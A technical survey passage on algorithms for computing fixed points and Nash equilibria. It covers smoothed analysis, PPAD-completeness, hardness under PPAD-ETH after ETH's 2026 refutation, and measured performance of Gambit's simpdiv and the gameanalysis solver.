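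A method that needs few evaluations can still take a lot of computation, because the program must also decide where to evaluate next. The algorithm in *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* (2026) uses each value to rule out part of the cube, then looks for a central point of what remains. This requires volume calculations, and the paper gives a time bound of (log(1/ε))^O(d log d) for each one. The algorithm is for contractions, and better-response maps need not be contractions.

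Monotone maps on a grid, where raising some coordinates of the input never lowers any coordinate of the output, are also easier. Alfred Tarski's theorem guarantees a fixed point, and *The Mystery Deepens* (2026) reviews what is known about finding one. With N points along each side and a fixed dimension k, a recursive binary search needs O(log^k N) evaluations. The optimal number of evaluations is of order log² N in both two and three dimensions, but the exponent eventually rises for deterministic methods. *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds* (2026) proves a lower bound of order log³ N for these methods in dimension nine, and higher powers in higher dimensions. All these bounds grow much more slowly than the powers of N that arbitrary maps require.

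### Random perturbations

The hidden-path maps depend on a precise arrangement of very small movements, which a little noise might destroy. Smoothed analysis formalizes this idea. An adversary chooses the hardest instance, a random perturbation changes it slightly, and we calculate the expected amount of computation over the perturbation. Attias and colleagues apply it to both games and fixed points.

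For games, they subtract a small random cost from each player's payoff for each action. Their algorithm then searches a series of grids:

1. Guess which actions each player uses in equilibrium, and put a coarse grid on the strategy profiles that use only those actions.
2. Compute the deviation payoffs at each grid point. Near an equilibrium with this set of actions, all the actions in use must earn almost the same, and no unused action can earn much more. Discard the points that fail this test.
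3. Replace each remaining point with nearby points on a grid twice as fine, halve the tolerance of the test, and repeat.

The algorithm tries all the guesses if necessary. It always finds an ε-equilibrium, with or without random costs, because it never discards the points that approach an exact equilibrium. The random costs affect only how many other points survive. If a guess leaves R probabilities free to vary, halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of grid points by about 2^R. But a point survives only if R pairs of payoffs are nearly tied, and halving the tolerance divides the bound on the probability of this by 2^R. The two effects cancel, so the expected number of points to test in each round stays bounded however fine the grid becomes.

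With m players, the expected number of times the algorithm computes the payoff vector is at most

(1 + ⌈log₂(4m/ε)⌉) · (CmM)^(mn)

where C is a constant and M limits how concentrated the random costs can be. If each cost is uniform on an interval of width w, then M = 1/w. When m and M are constant, the bound is 2^O(n) · log(1/ε). It depends heavily on the size of the perturbation, however. For two players with five actions each, making the interval ten times narrower multiplies it by 10¹⁰.

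Adding independent noise to every entry of the payoff table gives a weaker bound, because a mixed strategy averages over many entries, which evens out the noise.

For maps on the Euclidean ball, a similar search discards every point that the map moves too far to be near a fixed point. It needs 2^O(d) · log(1/ε) expected evaluations if the Lipschitz constant is fixed and the perturbation spreads out the map's value at each point enough. Without the perturbation, the bound is (1/ε)^O(d). The improvement is much larger than for games, where the algebraic method already avoids a power of 1/ε. With the perturbation, the number of evaluations no longer grows exponentially with the number of digits of accuracy, but it still grows exponentially with d because Rubinstein's lower bound of 2^Ω(d) continues to hold.

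The proven bound again has large constants. For a map with Lipschitz constant 1 in four dimensions, it is more than 5 billion evaluations per round.

Attias and colleagues also analyse a path-following method for smooth maps. The method gradually changes a simple map with a known fixed point into the map of interest and follows the curve that the fixed point traces. Each step moves along the curve's tangent, then corrects the error with a Newton step. In the worst case, this curve can be exponentially long or nearly singular at some points. After a random perturbation, with probability at least 1 - p, the method finishes in time 2^O(d)/ε times a polynomial in 1/p.

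Neither result is about Scarf's path. The grid search follows no path, and the smooth method uses derivatives to choose its steps, whereas Scarf's method can move only one cell at a time. The theorem about smooth maps doesn't cover Nash's map, which has kinks. For triangulation-based methods, Attias and colleagues give only the worst-case number of evaluations, (1/ε)^Ω(d), and they do not show that random costs would shorten the path.

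## The complexity class PPAD and the limits of faster algorithms

Computer scientists wanted to know whether an algorithm could quickly find a Nash equilibrium from a game's payoff table, so they isolated the logic of Scarf's path and looked for other problems that shared it.

### The end of a line

We can treat each cell, including the artificial ones around the simplex, as a node and each door as a link between two nodes. No node has more than two links, and the only nodes with exactly one are the known start and the completely labelled cells.

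The links also have a direction. In a triangle, we cross every door with label 1 on our left and label 2 on our right. The path in the D = 4 example enters this way, since label 1 is above label 2 on the left side. Each new corner lies ahead of us and replaces the old corner that has the same label, so the rule also holds at the next door. A program can therefore determine from a single cell which door leads forward and which leads back. With more actions, the sign of a determinant replaces left and right.

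A line ends at a completely labelled cell if the labels 1, 2, 3 run anticlockwise, and begins there if they run clockwise. Every line has one beginning and one end, and one line begins at the artificial start. This explains Alexander's result that the anticlockwise cells outnumber the clockwise ones by one.

In the game where two players each get 1 for choosing the same action, the grid points along an interval have the labels 1, 2, 2, …, 1, 1, 1, 2. A door is a grid point with label 1. One line enters from the left and stops in the first cell. A separate line runs from the middle equilibrium to the one on the right.

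The graph can be enormous even when its description is short. With three actions and D = 2⁵⁰, there are about 10³⁰ cells, but about 100 bits are enough to specify one. The program that finds a cell's neighbours is no longer than it is for D = 4. Visiting every cell at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

In the End-of-line problem, the nodes are all strings of m bits. Two short programs compute a proposed successor and a proposed predecessor for any node. A link runs from u to v if the proposed successor of u is v and the proposed predecessor of v is u. The problem is to find, given a starting node with a link out and none in, any other node with exactly one link.

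A link exists only if both programs agree on it, so no node can have two links in or two links out, whatever the programs compute. The line from the start must therefore end somewhere, for the same reason that Scarf's path must.

Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument in a directed graph", in 1991. A search problem belongs to PPAD if we can translate it into End-of-line, and translate the answer back, in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length in bits.

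A related class, PPADS, accepts only the ends of lines as answers, not their beginnings. According to *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026), finding an equilibrium with index +1 is complete for this class.

### Why fixed points and equilibria belong to PPAD

Suppose a short program computes a map with Lipschitz constant L, and we want a point that the map moves by at most η. The earlier error bound shows that D = (n-1)(L+1)/η is large enough. D may be huge, but its number of digits grows only with the number of digits in n, L and 1/η. Every completely labelled cell gives a valid answer, whether a line begins or ends there, so this is an End-of-line problem.

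The same holds for approximate equilibria found with Nash's map. In rock-paper-scissors, the squared regret is at most 40/D, so D = 40 · 4ᵏ guarantees a regret of at most 2⁻ᵏ. This D quadruples with each additional bit of accuracy, but takes only 2k + 6 bits to write down.

Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD, as the Lemke-Howson path shows. With three or more players, the equilibria may be irrational, so Yannakakis includes only the problem of finding an approximate equilibrium, with ε written in binary. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) cites an extension by Kousha Etessami to games played move by move, with any number of players, if all players remember their earlier moves and information.

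These problems are probably easier than the NP-complete ones. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that we can check quickly. For example, 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on at most three variables each. If we could translate every such list into a game and read the answer from any of its equilibria, an equilibrium would also be a short certificate that a list has no solution. Most complexity theorists doubt that such certificates always exist. This argument need not apply when we ask for a particular equilibrium. Yannakakis notes that finding the one with the highest payoff for a player is NP-hard even in two-player games.

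### Turning a line into a game

A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it. Papadimitriou proved that finding approximate fixed points is PPAD-complete in three dimensions, and Chen and Deng later proved the same for two. The proofs draw the lines of an End-of-line problem as thin tubes and define a map, much like the hidden-path maps, that has approximate fixed points only at the ends of the tubes.

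In two dimensions the tubes may cross. Chen and Deng reconnect them at each crossing so that both lines turn instead of going straight on. This changes which start is connected to which end, but it doesn't create or remove any starts or ends, and any of them except the given start is a solution to End-of-line.

In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) extended the PPAD-hardness result from fixed points of maps to Nash equilibria of games. They represented numbers as the probabilities in players' mixed strategies, and chose payoffs so that these probabilities satisfy the required arithmetic relations at every equilibrium.

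For example, suppose player U chooses action 1 with probability u, and we want player V to choose action 1 with probability αu, where α is between 0 and 1. We add a player W:

- W earns α from action 1 if U chooses action 1, and earns 1 from action 2 if V chooses action 1. The expected payoffs are therefore αu and v, where v is V's probability of choosing action 1.
- V earns 1 by choosing the same action as W.

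If v were below αu, W would choose action 1 and V would copy W, making v equal to 1, which is not below αu. If v were above αu, W would choose action 2 and V would copy W, making v equal to 0, which is not above αu. So every equilibrium has v = αu.

In an ε-equilibrium, v still equals αu to within 3ε. Suppose v is below αu by δ. Then W can put probability at most ε/δ on action 2, so V could gain at least δ - 2ε by always choosing action 1. This gain cannot exceed ε, so δ is at most 3ε. The same bound holds if v is above αu.

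Similar groups of players add, subtract and compare numbers. A comparison gives an arbitrary result when the numbers are equal, because the player is then indifferent between two actions and may choose either. Daskalakis and colleagues evaluate the map at many nearby points and average the results, so a few arbitrary comparisons have little effect on the average.

Some players represent a point x, others calculate f(x), and a last group copies the result back to the players who represent x. In an equilibrium, x and f(x) must be equal apart from rounding errors, so x is an approximate fixed point.

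This game has many players, each of whom interacts with only a few others. Daskalakis and colleagues replace them with four representatives, each standing for a group of the original players. A representative chooses one player from its group and an action for that player. A separate high-stakes game, similar to matching pennies, forces each representative to divide probability almost equally among the players in its group. The way it divides a player's share among that player's actions then gives the player's strategy in the original game.

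Two separate proofs soon reduced the number of players to three, but assigning small players to representatives doesn't work with only two. Chen and colleagues instead encode the calculation directly in the two players' probabilities, using small changes to the payoffs for each operation. They show that computing equilibria and computing fixed points are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. Symmetric games are no easier, because the construction by Gale, Kuhn and Tucker turns any two-player game into a symmetric one.

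### How accurate must the answer be?

In three dimensions, each coordinate needs many bits to distinguish an exponential number of nodes. The 3ε error must be smaller than the value of the last bit, so the original proof establishes hardness only for exponentially small ε. Chen and colleagues put the lines in a high-dimensional grid with a constant number of points along each side. Each coordinate then needs only a few bits, so the proof works for a much larger ε.

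The following table gives the results for n actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1:

| Players | Allowed regret | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | PPAD-complete |
| 3 or more | exponentially small | PPAD-complete |
| 2 or more | 1/nᶜ, for any fixed c > 0 | PPAD-complete |
| 2 | some small constant | about n^(log n) time, assuming PPAD-ETH |
| 2 | just above 0.3095 | polynomial time |
| 3 | just above 0.5 | polynomial time |

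By the result in the third row, no algorithm runs in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that if the PPAD-ETH hypothesis is true, then for some constant ε, checking all strategies that mix only a few actions has a nearly optimal running time.

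Rubinstein did not calculate the constant. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) points out that it would be extremely small, so a fast algorithm for a regret of 0.001 remained possible. The polynomial-time guarantees in the last two rows come from Deng, Li and colleagues' survey of earlier work in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026). The gap between these guarantees and the proven hardness is therefore very wide for two players.

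The gap narrows with more players. Deng and colleagues show that for every fixed ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-equilibrium is as hard as Rubinstein's problem, again assuming PPAD-ETH. They start from a hard game G and build a larger game in which the average payoff is always low. Unless a program can recover an approximate equilibrium of G from the players' strategies, every player has a deviation that earns almost 1. Any ε-equilibrium of the larger game therefore yields an approximate equilibrium of G.

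Small games are still easy to solve despite these results. In a two-player game without ties, once we know which actions each player uses with positive probability, we can find the equilibrium by solving linear equations. With five actions per player, there are only 31 · 31 = 961 combinations to try, but with 50 there are about 10³⁰.

### Three tasks with different difficulty

#### A point near an exact equilibrium

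An ε-equilibrium may be far from any exact equilibrium. In a two-player game, an exact equilibrium can still be computed because its probabilities are fractions with polynomially many digits.

With three or more players, expected payoffs can contain products of opponents' probabilities, so a game can be built in which equilibrium probabilities are the result of repeated squaring. Squaring 1/2 ten times gives 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, and squaring it k times gives 2 to the power -2ᵏ. A payoff difference this small can determine which action a player uses at an exact equilibrium, but it need not affect the choice at an ε-equilibrium unless ε is even smaller. Writing down such an ε takes about 2ᵏ bits.

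Etessami and Yannakakis defined the class FIXP for the problem of computing exact fixed points of maps built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maxima and minima. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a game with three or more players is complete for this class. If the maps may multiply variables only by constants, the class equals PPAD.

They also proved that estimating a single probability in some exact three-player equilibrium, to within any fixed error below 1/2, is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem. That problem asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. The sum and the given number can be extremely close, and at the time nobody had shown that the problem was even in NP.

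#### The end of one particular path

Scarf's program follows the line from its starting point to its end while storing only the current cell. Finding that end is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Papadimitriou proved that following a given End-of-line path to its end is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. A computer with limited memory passes through a sequence of configurations. Charles Bennett showed how to make a computation reversible, so that every configuration has at most one predecessor and one successor. The configurations then form a line, and following it to its end gives the result of the computation.

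In 2011 Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Rahul Savani proved the same for the equilibria that the Lemke-Howson algorithm finds, whichever label the user allows to be missing. Their result also covers Harsanyi's tracing procedure for two-player games. Goldberg later extended it to the path that starts on the boundary of a labelled triangle. That proof could not use Chen and Deng's trick of reconnecting lines where they cross, because reconnecting them changes where the path ends.

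These PSPACE-hardness results apply to finding the equilibrium at the end of a particular path, not to finding an arbitrary one. Computing each player's regret is enough to check an ε-equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the equilibrium lies at the end of that path. An algorithm that needs only some equilibrium may return one from a different path, or find one without following a path. The freedom to use another method can matter a lot, as it does in linear programming. Many versions of the simplex algorithm take exponentially many steps on some problems, but Yannakakis notes that completely different methods solve linear programs in polynomial time.

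### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that their AI models found. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, gives OpenAI's running time as

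2^O(n log log n/√log n)

times a polynomial in the length of the formula. The exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, but very slowly. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), no algorithm of this general design would gain on the best earlier ones for 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

The lower bounds for finding *any* approximate equilibrium assume PPAD-ETH rather than ETH. PPAD-ETH is the hypothesis that End-of-line takes 2^Ω̃(n) steps when the successor and predecessor programs have total length n. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor that is a power of log n. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms save only such a factor in the exponent, so they don't contradict PPAD-ETH.

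The hypotheses are nevertheless connected, because we can write the condition "this node is not the start and has exactly one link" as a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to n. A 3-SAT algorithm can then find an end without following any line. The October algorithms would therefore have refuted a stricter PPAD-ETH with a lower bound of 2^(cn) steps. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute the actual PPAD-ETH.

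*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which rules out such an algorithm. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt introduced SH in 1990. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1-δ)) steps for any constant δ > 0. The paper shows that many bounds based on ETH still hold under SH with a slightly smaller exponent.

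| Lower bound | Original assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-player ε-equilibrium, for some constant ε | PPAD-ETH | unchanged |
| Any ε-equilibrium with enough players, for each ε < 1 | PPAD-ETH | unchanged |
| Any two-player ε-equilibrium, with ε shrinking as n grows | PPAD-ETH and PCP for PPAD | now needs only PPAD-ETH |
| A two-player ε-equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff | ETH | needs a replacement such as SH |

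Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein proved the bound in the last row in 2015. They turn a formula of size s into a game with roughly N = 2^√s actions, so s is about (log N)². If solving the formula takes 2^(s^(1-δ)) steps, as SH lets us assume, then solving the game takes about N^((log N)^(1-2δ)) steps. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the power 1-2δ can be arbitrarily close to 1, which gives the bound of about N^(log N).

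*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) gives the bound for shrinking ε, showing that the exponent log N/ε² in the method based on short lists of actions is essentially the best possible. For 100 actions and ε = 0.1, this expression is about 460 with natural logarithms, and halving ε raises it to more than 1,800.

Golowich also assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which concerns circuits made of arithmetic and comparison steps like those above, with results fed back as inputs. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) defines the conjecture as the claim that, for some constants, it is PPAD-hard to find values that approximately satisfy nearly all the steps, even if the remaining small fraction may fail completely. As Deng and colleagues report, OpenAI has proved this conjecture. The proof converts the original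 problem into one whose size is only slightly more than linear in the original size, so the running time in PPAD-ETH carries over.

Allowing no failures makes it possible to find the exact error at which such circuits become easy to solve. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-complete if the allowed error per step is below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time if it is 1/6 or more.

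### Could PPAD still be easy?

Nobody has proved that any problem in PPAD needs more than polynomial time. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because we can check an answer to End-of-line quickly, and if P equalled NP we could also find one quickly. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes P versus NP as open on 3 December 2026.

Cryptography provides other evidence that PPAD is hard. One approach starts with a long calculation that nobody knows how to shorten. Each node on the line contains the result after some number of steps and a short proof that it is correct. The successor program performs one more step and updates the proof. To find an end, an algorithm must either complete the calculation or forge a proof of a false result.

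Researchers have built such lines from several assumptions, including the difficulty of solving linear equations with small random errors. One construction combined an assumption about algebraic groups with ETH, so it has lost part of its support, but others don't use ETH. The latest evidence concerns Tarski's monotone maps. Finding their fixed points is also a PPAD problem, so *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) implies that a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player Nash equilibria would break the same cryptographic assumptions.

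## Software and measured performance

Worst-case results are of little use for predicting how long a program takes on an ordinary game. Two free programs apply Scarf's method to games, and published tests compare one of them with alternatives.

### Gambit's simpdiv

Gambit's program, simpdiv (short for simplicial subdivision), implements the 1987 algorithm of van der Laan, Talman and van der Heyden on the simplotope, so it accepts finite games with any number of players.

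In Gambit 16.6.0 (2026), the search starts by default at the centre, where each player chooses every action with equal probability. After finding an approximate fixed point, simpdiv doubles D and searches again from that point. It stops when no player's regret exceeds 10⁻⁸ times the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors this limit is 2 · 10⁻⁸. If regret falls in proportion to 1/D, reaching the default limit takes about 27 doublings, compared with about 10 for a limit of 10⁻³.

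Users have been able to set the limit since Gambit 16.2.0. The 2023 manual for version 16.1.1 lists no such option and describes the final profile only as having a small maximum regret. The published timings below come from an even older version.

Since grid points have rational coordinates, simpdiv reports probabilities as fractions unless the user asks for decimals. Each starting profile leads to at most one equilibrium. To look for others, users can supply a list of starting profiles or let the program draw them at random. The Python interface to Gambit has a setting called "leash", which limits the number of grid steps. A low limit saves time when the path is long, but the search may end without finding an equilibrium.

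### The gameanalysis module

The fixed-point module in gameanalysis uses Kuhn and MacKinnon's sandwich method on a single simplex, with the real grid between two artificial layers. It takes a map, a starting point and the grid denominator D. It rounds the starting point to a nearby grid point and searches from there, labelling each real grid point with the coordinate that the map reduces most. When the search adds a corner in the last layer, it stops and returns the average of the other n corners.

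For example, suppose we apply Nash's map to rock-paper-scissors with D = 8 and start at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which is the grid point (4, 2, 2). The three artificial corners (5, 2, 2), (4, 3, 2) and (4, 2, 3) have labels 1, 2 and 3. Leaving out the extra coordinate, the search is:

| New corner | Layer | Label | Corner dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 2) | middle | 1 | (5, 2, 2) |
| (3, 3, 2) | middle | 1 | (4, 2, 2) |
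| (3, 3, 3) | starting | 2 | (4, 3, 2) |
| (3, 2, 3) | middle | 3 | (4, 2, 3) |
| (2, 3, 3) | middle | 2 | (3, 3, 3) |
| (2, 3, 2) | last | 4 | none |

The average of (3, 3, 2), (3, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 3) is exactly the equilibrium, and the search evaluated the map only four times. Most games are less symmetric and need several grids.

A second function in gameanalysis chooses the grids. It first computes the regret of the starting strategy. If this is above 0.001, it runs the search with D = 8 and repeats it, doubling D each time, until the regret of the result is low enough. Users can set a coarser first grid, but a finer setting has no effect. Unlike Gambit's limit, the 0.001 isn't scaled to the payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by 100 makes it 100 times stricter.

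A search can fail because the program computes the first label at the starting point before rounding it to the grid. Suppose action 1 always earns more than action 2, and the search starts at (0.98, 0.02) with D = 8. The nearest grid point is (8, 0), which gives action 2 zero probability. But Nash's map reduces the probability of action 2 at the unrounded point, so the first label is 2. The next corner would then have a negative coordinate, and the program stops with an error. Labelling the rounded point would prevent this.

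### Running times on small games

Berg and Sandholm (2017), in *Exclusion Method for Finding Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Games*, timed simpdiv and five other Gambit programs on games that had three players with three actions each. The games came from GAMUT, a program that generates many standard types of game. The target was a regret of at most 0.001. They used version 16.0 of simpdiv because version 15.0 had a bug.

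They also tested their own exclusion method, which comes with a guarantee. It divides the space of strategy profiles into boxes and computes the regret at the centre of each box. For example, if regret is 0.3 at the centre and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, no equilibrium lies within 0.15 of the centre. The method discards the boxes it can rule out this way and cuts the others in half.

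Three years later, *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2020) tested another guaranteed method on the same types of game. The method gives each action a yes-or-no variable that requires the action either to have probability 0 or to be a best reply. New variables stand for products of probabilities, so every equation is at most quadratic. The commercial solver Gurobi then searches for a solution.

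The table gives average times in seconds, along with the share of games that simpdiv failed to solve:

| Type of game | simpdiv | simpdiv unsolved | Exclusion method | Ganzfried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariant | 0.67 | 2.8% | 95 | 0.030 |
| Random graphical | 0.17 | 3% | 35,000 | 0.016 |
| Polymatrix | 0.07 | 0.3% | 172 | 0.008 |
| Six other types | 0.05–0.06 | 0–0.6% | 2.8–880 | 0.001–0.010 |

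In these covariant games, the players' payoffs tend to move in opposite directions. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on that player's neighbours in a network. A polymatrix game is a sum of two-player games.

The exclusion method and Ganzfried's method solved every game, but simpdiv left some unsolved even though its algorithm is guaranteed to reach an approximate equilibrium. Berg and Sandholm counted a game as unsolved if the program got stuck, returned nothing or missed the target. They did not report these outcomes separately, so some failures may come from long paths and others from programming errors. They rated simpdiv as one of the three best programs in Gambit. Logit was the most consistent Gambit program, taking 0.05 to 0.06 seconds on every type of game and leaving at most 1% of the games unsolved.

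Ganzfried reprinted the 2017 times for simpdiv, which come from a different computer, instead of rerunning it. Several quite different Gambit programs also average close to 0.05 seconds, so startup may account for much of that time. The tenfold advantage over simpdiv on the easiest games is therefore uncertain.

### Harder games

Many GAMUT games are easy because they have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes or the probabilities are simple fractions. Berg and Sandholm also tried a crude search that checks every profile whose probabilities are multiples of 1/3, then every profile whose probabilities are multiples of 1/18. It solved every game in seven of the nine types, averaging 0.05 seconds or less. On the covariant games it averaged 80 seconds and failed 16% of the time.

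Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*. They generated games of five GAMUT types, with up to six players and six actions each, and looked for pure-strategy equilibria, which are easy to find. Only the random graphical games consistently had none, so they used 96 of these for their comparison.

Their method minimizes the largest product of an action's probability and the gap between its payoff and the best payoff. This largest product is 0 at an equilibrium, and the regret is at most the product times the number of actions. A fast local optimizer first finds a good candidate. A slower search then divides up the remaining space and discards regions that cannot contain a better one. With a limit of one hour per game, the method solved all 96 games, while two earlier guaranteed methods solved 19 and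 20. One of those earlier methods, a formulation solved with Gurobi, uses transformations similar to Ganzfried's.

Černý and colleagues did not time simpdiv on these games, because earlier work had found such solver-based methods faster than Gambit's. But Ganzfried's simpdiv figures cover only the small GAMUT games above, so we can't infer from them how simpdiv would perform with six players.

Ganzfried also tested his method on games with independent random payoffs, and its running time rose quickly with the number of players. It averaged 0.02 seconds with three players and three actions each, and 1.4 seconds with four players. With five players, it reached the 15-minute limit in 58% of the games. The exclusion method was slower on the smaller games but reached the limit in only 46% of the five-player games.

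### A game with nine equilibria

Speed is not the only consideration when a game has many equilibria. Theodore Turocy, one of Gambit's developers, ran its programs on one example in a workshop notebook, *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* (2016). The game has three players with two actions each. If player 3 chooses action 1, everyone gets a positive payoff when players 1 and 2 choose the same action, and 0 otherwise. If player 3 chooses action 2, everyone gets a positive payoff when players 1 and 2 choose different actions, and 0 otherwise. The game has nine equilibria, the most possible for a game of this size whose equilibria are all isolated.

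Simpdiv found the same equilibrium, in which all three players always choose action 1, from the centre and from five random starting profiles. Each random start reached it on the first grid, with D = 32.

Gambit's global Newton program found seven equilibria in one run, but not the one that simpdiv found. It changes the payoffs until the game has only one equilibrium, then follows that equilibrium as the payoffs return to their original values. The path can pass through the original game several times, yielding an equilibrium each time. The ninth equilibrium came from logit, which starts with players who choose at random and gradually makes them more likely to pick the better action.

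Turocy called logit the most reliable of these programs for finding one equilibrium, but added that this was not a theoretical claim, because he had spent more time implementing it carefully. The same caution applies to the failure rates in the 2017 comparison, which reflect particular programs as well as the methods behind them.

### Faster methods without a guarantee

For symmetric games with many players, Bryce Wiedenbeck and Erik Brinkman recommend two other methods in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*. One is replicator dynamics, which multiplies each action's probability by its payoff and rescales. The other is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the strategy in the direction that most quickly reduces the summed gains of all actions that beat the average. Neither is certain to find an equilibrium, and they can fail on different games.

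Replicator dynamics does not converge to the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors unless it starts there. If we add 2 to every payoff to make them all positive, each step multiplies the three probabilities by 1 + u₁/2, 1 + u₂/2 and 1 + u₃/2. The deviation payoffs u₁, u₂ and u₃ sum to 0, so these factors average 1, and their product is below 1 unless all three are equal. The product x₁x₂x₃, which is largest at the equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), therefore falls at every step that starts elsewhere. From (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), one step leads to (0.4, 0.315, 0.285), and regret rises from 0.1 to 0.115.

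Gradient descent works well on this game. At (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), only paper has a gain, which is x₁ - x₃, so the method moves probability from rock to scissors. Moving 0.05 gives (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) and cuts the regret to 0.05.

A three-player game reverses the result. Suppose action 2 always earns 0. Action 1 earns 1 if the two opponents choose the same action as each other, and -0.8 if they choose differently. When everyone plays action 1 with probability p, its deviation payoff is

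0.1 + 3.6(p - 0.5)²

This payoff is always positive, so the only symmetric equilibrium is p = 1, and replicator dynamics approaches it from any positive p. The regret is (1 - p) times this payoff. It has a second local minimum of about 0.049 near p = 0.53, and gradient descent with small steps gets stuck there from any start below about p = 0.80.

That low point does not stop Scarf's method, because the labels record only which probability falls. If we start the gameanalysis function at p = 0.53, it searches seven grids, from D = 8 to D = 512, and ends at p ≈ 0.999 with a regret just below 0.001. It evaluates Nash's map 17 times in total.

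Wiedenbeck and Brinkman judge replicator dynamics and gradient descent to be "many orders of magnitude faster" than guaranteed methods such as simplicial subdivision. They timed only replicator dynamics and gradient descent, so their results don't show how large the gap is for a particular game. A typical test in their paper makes 100 runs of 1,000 steps each, or 100,000 evaluations of the deviation payoffs. Scarf's method can require far fewer evaluations when there are only a few actions.

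The fast methods can also use a graphics processor to compute the deviation payoffs for many runs at once. In Scarf's method, each label determines which point to visit next, so a single search cannot use the hardware this way. With graphics processors and better data structures, Wiedenbeck and Brinkman made replicator dynamics about 10,000 times faster than the previous implementation. Gradient descent took about ten times as long as replicator dynamics.

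### Cheap runs first

Researchers usually run the fast methods from many starting points and keep only the results with low regret. This check is essential for replicator dynamics, which can stop at a corner that is not an equilibrium. Running both replicator dynamics and gradient descent also finds more equilibria than running either alone. In one game with 100 players and three actions, Wiedenbeck and Brinkman found three equilibria that both methods reached, two more with replicator dynamics alone and six more with gradient descent alone.

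The main solver in gameanalysis automates this procedure. It starts both methods from the uniform strategy, each single action, several other mixtures and as many random mixtures as the user requests. It keeps strategies with regret below 0.001 and merges those that are almost identical. If none remain, it returns an empty list by default.

Users who need an answer can set the `at_least_one` option. If the fast methods find no equilibrium, the solver then runs Scarf's method once, starting from the strategy with the lowest regret found so far. The developers "almost never" recommend calling Scarf's method directly, because its running time can be exponential.

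For games whose players differ, Berg and Sandholm similarly suggest trying a fast method first and using the exclusion method if it fails, or running the two in parallel.

### When the guarantee is affordable

In a symmetric game, the number of actions matters most. The table below assumes D = 512, the last grid in the three-player example. The second column estimates how many cells a straight path crosses. The third gives the number of grid points, which is the most labels a program could need to compute if it saves them. The last column assumes each label takes a microsecond to compute, which is realistic only for a small game and fast code.

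| Actions | Cells on a straight path | All grid points | Time to label all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 132,000 | 0.13 seconds |
| 4 | 3,100 | 23 million | 23 seconds |
| 5 | 5,100 | 2.9 billion | 49 minutes |
| 10 | 23,000 | 7 · 10¹⁸ | 230,000 years |

With three or four actions, the running time on this grid is manageable even in the worst case. With five, it depends on how long each label takes to compute. In the game with 100 players and five actions, each label requires a pass through 22 million payoffs. At a billion payoffs per second, a straight path would take about two minutes, but labelling every grid point would take two years. With ten actions, the guarantee is useful only if the path happens to be short.

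McLennan and Ramsay (2012), in *Fixed Points and Imitation Games*, were pessimistic about Scarf's algorithm in high dimensions. They wrote that it remains important in theory but has not proved very useful in practice, because its path can be long and winding. Their manual accompanies a competing program that combines McLennan and Tourky's imitation games with random search and Newton's method. They reported good preliminary experience with the program but gave no timings.

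If every player needs a separate simplex, the number of dimensions also grows with the number of players. The published times support using simpdiv for games with three players who have three actions each, which already have six dimensions. For larger games, the 2025 results favour the newer solver-based methods, which also have a guarantee.

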